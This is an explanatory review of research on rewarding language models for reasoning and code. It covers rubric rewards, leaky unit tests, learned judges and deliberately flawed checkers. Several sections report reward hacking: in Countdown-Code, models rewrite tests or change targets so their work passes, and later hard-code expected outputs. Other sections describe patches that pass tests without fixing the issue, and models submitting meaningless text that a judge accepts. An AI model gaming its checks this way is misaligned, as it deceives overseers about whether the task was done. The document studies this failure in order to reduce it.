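Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key covers much more of the task than counting the words in a recipe does, but it ignores the working. A valid derivation, a lucky mistake and a recalled answer all earn the same reward if they end in the same number.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem is to find where it started. A small model trained only on final answers undid the moves one at a time but counted each move as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. It still reached the right answer, (−7, −1), because this process returns every point to its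 starting position after two rounds. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

### Six kinds of unsound solution

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which the researchers had trained on about 9,000 problems. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read four of its solutions to each of 170 questions from four mathematics tests. Of the 403 solutions with right answers in their comparison, they judged the reasoning unsound in 152 (38%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways unsound reasoning can reach a right answer, and the annotators' labels helped refine it.

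| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
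| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |

(The counts add up to 131, fewer than the 152 unsound solutions in the paper's comparison of human and machine verdicts.)

Some faults are more serious than others. One extra line would fix a missing check that x isn't zero, but cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for nearly every other fraction.

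Larger models also reached right answers by unsound reasoning. The researchers collected 32 questions for which every right answer from their small model had been unsound, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen for the small model's unsound reasoning, these rates are weak evidence of how often the larger models reason unsoundly in mathematics generally. The annotators noted that o4-mini wrote very brief solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

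### Miracle steps and memory

A miracle step is a jump to a correct result that the preceding work does not support. In one case, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then wrote the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model had seen some questions with their answers in its earlier training and was recalling the answers without being able to derive them. To test this, they made it answer with no working and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list included the right answer in 83% of the miracle-step cases and 63% of the other unsound cases.

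We would expect this if memory supplied the answers, but Yuan and colleagues describe the link as correlational. Simple problems or easily guessed answers could produce the same pattern. The annotated sample also contained only 21 miracle-step solutions, and the right answer was often on the list even when no miracle step occurred, at a rate of 63% for other faults.

### Training against a rubric

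To reward the reasoning, the researchers replaced the answer check with a judge that they call a rubric reward model. They built and used it as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria targeted the six faults, for example by requiring explicit links between steps, but had to allow any valid method. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself answered wrongly.
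2. Gemini scored a varied set of solutions against these rubrics, from 0 to 10.
3. A second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to predict Gemini's scores. It first imitated examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10.
4. During the main training, this second model read the problem, the rubric and the solution, wrote an analysis and gave a score. That score, divided by 10, was the reward.

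The answer-only and rubric runs were otherwise the same. Both used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

In a test, 17.6% of the solutions that the judge gave full marks were unsound. It was still better at finding unsound solutions than a similar-sized model that had a list of the six faults but no rubric for the problem.

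The main results use Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The "verified" version also requires Gemini to accept the reasoning behind that answer.

| Measure | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Right answers in the annotated sample | 403 | 457 |
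| Of these, sound according to annotators | 251 | 304 |
| Of these, unsound according to annotators | 152 | 153 |
| Miracle steps, counted by Gemini | 175 | 50 |

(The ordinary Pass@1024 figures are the verified scores plus the gaps that the paper reports between the two measures.)

The verified measure closely resembles the reward. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the judge, and determined which solutions counted as verified, using a prompt that lists the same six faults. A model could therefore gain on this measure by learning to write solutions that Gemini accepts. A problem also counts as solved if Gemini accepts just one of 1,024 solutions, so even rare mistakes by Gemini could raise both models' scores.

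However, the ordinary score, which is measured without a judge, also rose by 26 points. Gemini agreed with the annotators on about 88% of each model's solutions and was no more lenient towards the rubric-trained model, accepting 1 of that model's 153 unsound solutions and 8 of the other model's 152. It more often made the opposite mistake of flagging sound solutions. The annotators considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound.

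The annotators' verdicts show a smaller improvement than the headline figures. Rubric training produced 53 more sound solutions but left the number of unsound ones almost unchanged, so the unsound share of right answers fell only from 38% to 33%. The 71% drop in miracle steps is based on Gemini's classification. That count leaves out every solution that received full marks from Gemini's rubric scoring, which are the cases the reward could not have corrected.

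Some of the remaining faults are minor. Cases of outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for small errors. On the problem about the moving point, the rubric-trained model reached the right answer by validly showing that two rounds cancel out. It then made an arithmetic error in an unnecessary final check, so the solution was counted as unsound.

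The rise in sound solutions fits the coverage explanation, but the rubric reward also gave finer scores and drew on a much stronger model's knowledge of each problem. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from Gemini's ability, and did not test a version with the scores rounded to pass or fail.

### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

Even valid reasoning may have little to do with how the model got its answer, as with the sorted lists in the scheduling experiment. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues developed two measures of this problem in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

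Causal importance measures how much the written reasoning changes the model's answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer that it originally gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the differences:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

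JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason, every p_k would equal p_T and the score would be zero.

Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning contains enough information for someone else to reach an answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both answers match and 0 if they don't. Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid, so clear but wrong reasoning can score well.

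Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with rule-based checkers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix rearrangement task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that omitted the intermediate matrices.

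As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the one trained with reasoning, and was 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding only the final answer therefore taught useful reasoning on some tasks, but on others the reasoning contributed little or nothing to the score.

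One remedy was to show the model worked examples before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, the researchers used reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With 512 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.75, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. Accuracy also rose, but the examples taught methods for solving the tasks as well as a way of writing.

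The other remedy, which needed no examples, was to add either causal importance or sufficiency to the answer reward. Adding either one generally improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains remained under a stricter version of sufficiency that removed any restatement of the question from the reasoning. The causal importance reward needs no judge, because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities.

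### Legal answers and their grounds

People with legal questions need the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared an outcome reward with a learned reward for Chinese legal questions in *LexReward*. To build the learned reward, they scored sample answers using rules and a language model judge, then trained reward models to predict which of two answers had scored higher. One of these models evaluated the reasoning from the facts to the judgment.

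All reinforcement learning started from a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on examples. The table shows scores out of 100 on a test of reasoning about civil cases, graded by a language model.

| Model | Statutes | Final judgment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 42.10 | 26.46 | 53.55 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 39.40 | 36.06 | 55.99 |
| Then trained on the outcome reward | 37.90 | 37.64 | 55.29 |
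| Then trained on the learned reward | 39.55 | 38.49 | 56.40 |

The outcome reward improved the judgments but made the statutory basis slightly worse. The learned reward improved the judgments a little more, but its gain on statutes was only 0.15 points. The original model did better on statutes than any of the three trained versions.

The learned reward had a clearer advantage on a separate set of five tasks, including predicting charges and sentence lengths. It raised the average score from 60.62 to 66.66, while the outcome reward raised it to 60.86. But the outcome reward did better at predicting the relevant statute, scoring 80.45 against 78.64, possibly because the statute was part of the answer being checked. Cai and colleagues attribute the learned reward's success to its supervision of the reasoning, but the statute results only weakly support that claim.

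### Whether unsound solutions matter if the answer is right

Someone who needs only answers could accept unsound reasoning if it kept producing right answers on new problems. This may happen for some tasks. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, models whose reasoning had little effect were still accurate on puzzles of the same type. But a method that relies on coincidence, like the one for the moving point, should fail when the numbers change. The most direct test would be to change the numbers in problems a model had solved unsoundly and compare its results with those on problems it had solved soundly. None of these experiments did that, but one measured whether discouraging unsound solutions improves answers elsewhere.

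Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, kept the answer check and added a judge that looked for errors in the reasoning behind right answers. A sound right answer earned 1, an unsound right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, the effect of the middle score changes as the model improves:

| Group of eight rollouts | Advantage if sound | Advantage if right but unsound | Advantage if wrong |
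|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 sound, 2 unsound, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Later: 5 sound, 2 unsound, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Early in training, the update therefore encourages right answers reached by unsound reasoning, and it begins to discourage them once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. The researchers chose this because the unsound answers seemed to help early on. When they treated these answers as wrong from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024.

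With the new reward, a 32-billion-parameter model beat its answer-only counterpart on all six tests, and the average rose from 51.0 to 54.8. Although the model had trained only on mathematics, its scores also rose from 28.6 to 33.6 on programming problems and from 51.0 to 53.1 on graduate-level science questions. These scores depend only on the answers, so a judge's preference for careful writing doesn't explain the gain. In small samples of right answers checked by hand, 9 of 60 had unsound reasoning after this training, compared with 15 of 60 after answer-only training.

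The judge's mistakes did not help, since the trained model did worse when Ding and colleagues used a less accurate judge for the same job. One version of finer scoring also failed. It based the reward on the proportion of correct steps before the first error, which taught the model to leave out steps it was unsure of, and progress stalled.

Answer-only training can still improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for a simplified form of GRPO with large groups. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, b the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantages are

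$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

As long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, training favours sound reasoning on average, even though the checker grades only the answer. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after answer-only training, counting a problem as solved only if the answer was correct and a judge accepted the reasoning. The trained model did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

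But the proof averages over all unsound reasoning, most of which may lead to wrong answers. A particular shortcut can still be reinforced if it succeeds more often than the group as a whole, and a memorized answer could succeed every time. Suppose half the rollouts are sound and right 80% of the time, while the unsound half are right 20% of the time. The average advantage is then +0.6 for the sound half and −0.6 for the unsound half. If one of the unsound methods reaches the right answer 70% of the time, its average advantage is +0.4, so training makes it more common.

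This is consistent with what Ding and colleagues saw when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers alone. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers came from unsound reasoning throughout training, so the number of these answers grew along with the number of sound solutions.

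## Unit tests that accept wrong programs

A grader can check a program more thoroughly than it can check a final number, because it can run the code. The reward for code usually comes from unit tests, which compare the program's output with the expected output for particular inputs. But a test suite includes only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on the others.

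### How much wrong code gets through

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model writes this:

`def second_largest(nums): return sorted(nums)[-2]`

The function sorts the list and returns the second number from the end.

| Test input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 1, 4] | 4 | 4 |
| [10, 20] | 10 | 10 |
| [3, 3, 1] | 1 | 3 |

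With only the first three tests, the function earns full reward. The fourth reveals that it mishandles repeated numbers.

MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, averages about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small coding model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

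Larger tasks have the same weakness. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must write a patch (a change to the code) that fixes a reported issue in a real software project. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the official fix to check whether they behaved differently.

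| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch that behaved differently | Tasks where it differed on an input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks.

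These rates come from models that were asked to cheat. To see how often tests accept wrong patches without such a request, Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had already used as training examples. Language model reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 patches from one collection to be wrong fixes, and 5.4% of 485 from R2E-Gym.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang's main experiment tested whether training on a leaky test suite harms the model. Zhang preregistered the design and success criteria.

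To find where the original tests accepted wrong programs, Zhang first sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang then did two sets of five training runs, each 400 steps long, with the same 250 MBPP problems, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and settings. One set used the original tests as the reward, and the other used the additional tests instead. Zhang then scored all the models with the additional tests on 292 problems outside the training set.

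The audit predicted well where false positives would earn reward. On the problems it had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with the stricter ones, but accuracy on held-out problems was only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval, 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

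Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. In the other cases, the additional tests were often at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the problem did not allow.

The small effect on accuracy is also only partly reassuring, because training improved held-out scores by only about 2 points with either reward. A loss near the upper end of the interval would be about a third of that gain. On the held-out problems with leaky tests, Zhang found that the leaky reward lowered the Qwen model's score by 1.6 points, but this analysis was unplanned and a DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern.

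To find out whether the damage would appear later, Zhang trained the DeepSeek model and a Llama model for 800 steps, with three new runs per reward. Zhang measured how often every passing program in a group was a false positive, because the update then reinforces only wrong programs. The share of such groups did not grow in either model. This result is convincing for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

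Half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 problems, so repairing those test suites would prevent many of them. Zhang did not train a model with only those suites repaired. Replacing all 250 suites removed the inflated reward but improved held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points.

### Why the models did not exploit the leak

The label checker in the logic puzzles also accepted wrong answers, and there a model learned to produce them. The difference is probably that listing the labels is a single trick that works on every puzzle and is much easier than finding the rule. In MBPP, a bug that the tests miss in one problem usually doesn't help with the next, and a program with one subtle bug is about as hard to write as a correct one.

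GRPO also does not favour buggy programs over correct ones when both pass, since all the passing programs in a group get the same advantage. But in about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were false positives, so the update favoured wrong code. These programs did not converge on a common pattern. On the problem that leaked most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concluded that the tests were selecting existing errors and that training was not teaching new ones.

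This may not hold for more capable models. All of Zhang's models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and Rajan's results show that a stronger model can find gaps in tests that a weaker one misses. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as the model it trains improves.

### A test the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an easier exploit. The task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate check of the original problem, which did not affect the reward, showed when the model had cheated.

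When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the others improved at the game. Evidently, models don't always learn to use an available exploit, even when the same edit works on every problem.

Some models became much more likely to cheat after training on examples of cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two models that had previously resisted cheating now cheated on most problems, while others still cheated rarely or never. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data for one of the susceptible models, its cheating stayed near zero.

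The habit also carried over to HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, where the models could see some of the tests but not edit them. They cheated by writing the expected outputs into their code. A language model monitor checked for this in solutions that passed the visible tests. In two models, the share it flagged rose from 3–4% before any of this training to about 40% after it, and in a third it reached 17%.

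Training data for real software agents can contain similar examples. Rajan found wrong fixes, including one that detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

A test suite can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

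Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, compared how tests that reject correct fixes and tests that accept wrong ones affect training. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects, using two language models to find suspect tests. They counted a test as too strict only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix when they ran it, and 55% of the tasks they judged had at least one such test. Of the distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks, 26.1% broke something that had worked before.

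The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. For the first audited set, they replaced or repaired tasks whose tests were too strict. The second also had extra tests to catch wrong patches. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, including tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of software tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
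|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without tasks the starting model never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Correcting for overly strict tests raised the two scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The extra tests made no detectable difference to either score, which agrees with the result on MBPP. They lowered training reward by about 13 points on the tasks that had them, almost entirely by rejecting patches the model would have written anyway.

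However, the extra tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches and covered 143 of the 512 tasks. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model could have become more reliable without scoring higher. Zhang and colleagues note that *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reported a held-out gain from stronger tests, in single runs on 4,889 tasks whose tests had been too loose. In the same paper, training on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original, unrepaired tests still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%.

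One example suggests that strict tests can reward the wrong behavior as well as fail to reward good work. An issue in pandas, a Python data library, requested a warning about an outdated feature but did not specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence that the project's developers had used. All eight patches in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced this sentence passed. Four others failed only this test. The update therefore rewarded matching the wording, even though the model could not have known it from the issue.

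On a separate set of 100 tasks, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the model trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0%. In this experiment, a flawed exact check made a model generalize worse, but mainly by rejecting correct programs rather than accepting wrong ones.

### Judges in place of tests

A judge can score a patch without running it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read the full record of an agent's work and predict whether its patch would pass the tests. The judge's score, s, is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no". The researchers used this score alone, test results alone, or a combination of the two to train a 30-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO. The combined reward was:

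- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests;
- s if it failed them;
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the judge can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. It can only rank patches with the same test result against each other, which limits the harm from its mistakes.

The model trained with the combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. Training with the judge alone brought faster progress at first, but progress slowed later. The table shows the scores on four other benchmarks.

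| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The good judge alone did about as well as the tests. Shum and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining them to finer scores. Wider coverage may also have helped, but the judge had learned from test results, so it may have missed some of the same errors.

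Choosing a judge by how well it picks the best of many patches is risky, as the last row shows. In an early comparison, two judges were about equally good at this, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But one often gave low scores to patches that worked and high scores to patches that did not, and training with it became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Even picking the best of many programs can expose a judge's weaknesses. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, M and Karmakar (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate MBPP programs without running them. They compared the test score of its top choice with the score from using the tests to choose. Haiku's choice achieved 83.5% of that score when it had two programs to choose from, but only 72.9% when it had 32. More candidates gave Haiku more opportunities to overrate a bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, declined only slightly, from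 85.5% to 82.1%, which could be chance.

M and Karmakar also trained a model with GRPO against a fixed learned reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%.

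## Replacing the answer matcher with a judge

In the coding experiments, the exact checks let some wrong programs through. Mathematics usually has a stricter check called an answer matcher, a script that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones because they are written differently from the key. A judge that understands notation can accept these answers, but it makes other mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit.

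### Right answers in the wrong notation

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025, later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three popular answer matchers on a strong reasoning model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after checking on 200 examples that these closely agreed with people's. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 99% or higher for all three matchers. Recall, the share of right answers that a matcher accepted, averaged 86% for the weakest matcher and 92–93% for the other two.

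One question asked for an acute angle, and the matcher rejected the model's correct answer of 45° because the answer key had π/4. In another case, the key used the symbol for a binomial coefficient and the model wrote the same quantity as a fraction.

Recall was lower on harder problems, falling to 78% for one matcher on the most difficult set. It also tended to be lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. Some errors come from how developers configure the matcher. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

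To recover the lost rewards, Huang and colleagues had a judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, re-examine every answer the matcher rejected. The judge could therefore add rewards but not remove any. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with either the matcher alone or the matcher plus a judge. The table shows each run's best average score over six mathematics tests.

| Reward used in training | Tests graded by a matcher | Tests graded by GPT-4o |
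|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Matcher alone | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Matcher and original judge | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Matcher and fine-tuned judge | 58.1 | 59.9 |

Adding the original judge raised the average by 3.2 points when a matcher graded the tests and by 2.0 points when GPT-4o did. The 2.0-point gain is probably the fairer measure, because a matcher also rejects right answers when it grades a test. All of that gain came from two sets of competition problems, and the model trained with the judge scored 3.3 points lower on another test, Minerva Math.

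A study that Gupta and Joshi list found that correcting a matcher's wrong rejections gave a similar gain of 2.6 points. Even without the corrections, the matcher produced most of the improvement over the starting model.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping only those that matched GPT-4o's. On answers the matcher had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

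During training, however, this judge's rewards matched GPT-4o's verdicts closely for only about 450 steps. The reward then rose sharply, but the share of answers GPT-4o accepted did not. The model had started submitting meaningless text as its answer, and the judge was accepting it as equivalent to the key. Accuracy on the tests fell, and training eventually collapsed. With the original judge, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

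The scores in the table don't show this collapse because they come from each run's best checkpoint. Stopping early would have preserved most of the benefit. The sudden jump in reward led the researchers to look for an exploit.

The researchers also tested various judges on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Two judges trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were almost never fooled. The fine-tuned judge was fooled more often than the original by some kinds of answer and less often by others. It accepted one kind of meaningless text 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the original, yet the model exploited this weakness only in the fine-tuned judge.

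The prompts may explain part of this difference. The original judge's prompt had an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, and the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question but left out that instruction. The experiment therefore does not show that fine-tuning alone caused the failure.

### Why accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide

A judge's mistake that is too rare to matter in a test on fixed answers can become common once a model trains against the judge. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that reliably fools the judge. This lowers the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues' training used 1,024 questions per step with eight rollouts each, so such an answer would appear about eight times in every step. If the other seven rollouts for a hard question all fail, the one that fools the judge gets an advantage of +2.65,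 the highest possible in a group of eight. If the same trick works on every question, each success makes the model more likely to use it on all of them.

The judge may also have been unprepared for meaningless text, because its fine-tuning data consisted of verdicts on a reasoning model's serious attempts at problems, which probably included little such text.

A judge can become less reliable simply because the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Chance also affects whether training succeeds. In another study they describe, a model trained against the same pass/fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs, so the judge's accuracy could not have predicted which runs would fail.

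This problem predates RLVR. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in learned reward models and derived formulas for how the damage develops as training continues. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as evidence that training eventually overoptimizes any learned proxy.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

A real judge makes many kinds of mistake at once, so it is hard to tell which ones harm the trained model. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding one kind of error at a time. They trained two models for 500 steps with each flawed checker, then tested them on 500 new sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

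| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common typesetting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
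| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues say random errors cause a delay, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up near the same level. This fits Qwen's results better than OLMo's, since OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. More training might have closed the gap. Random errors did not improve either model, but they had little chance to act as a regularizer because the models saw new sums at every step and had no fixed set of problems to overfit.

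Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers with the typesetting mark, the models wrote their answers differently. The researchers also tried a checker that rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the sums. This is possible only when there is another way to write the answer, so a model would learn nothing about a topic if the checker rejected every answer on it.

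These results favour the answer matcher. Its usual mistake is to reject unfamiliar notation, which a model can avoid by writing answers in a form the matcher accepts.

Accepting near misses was more harmful. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the answers in most groups tied and the models stopped improving. They didn't get worse, because aiming for an approximately right answer still requires doing much of the calculation.

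The researchers then removed half of the accepted range, so that the checker tolerated errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This checker had a lower error rate before training, but it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. It had probably trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

### Which false positives do the most damage

The two keywords had very different effects because the models used them differently. With "Certainly", a model mostly added the word to the start of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", it wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by invented output. It couldn't run the program, so the number it gave was arbitrary.

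Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to the outputs containing t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, |S_t| is the number of them, and A*ᵢ is the advantage of output i under the perfect checker.

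Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and four are right. A perfect checker gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If "Certainly" appears in three right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage, the average over the answers containing it, is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If "python" appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. A flawed checker that accepts every answer containing "Certainly" therefore reinforces a habit found mostly in right answers, while one that accepts every answer containing "python" reinforces a habit found mostly in wrong ones.

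How often the trigger appears before training also matters. The researchers ran OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5–15% of the outputs before training. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
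| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering.

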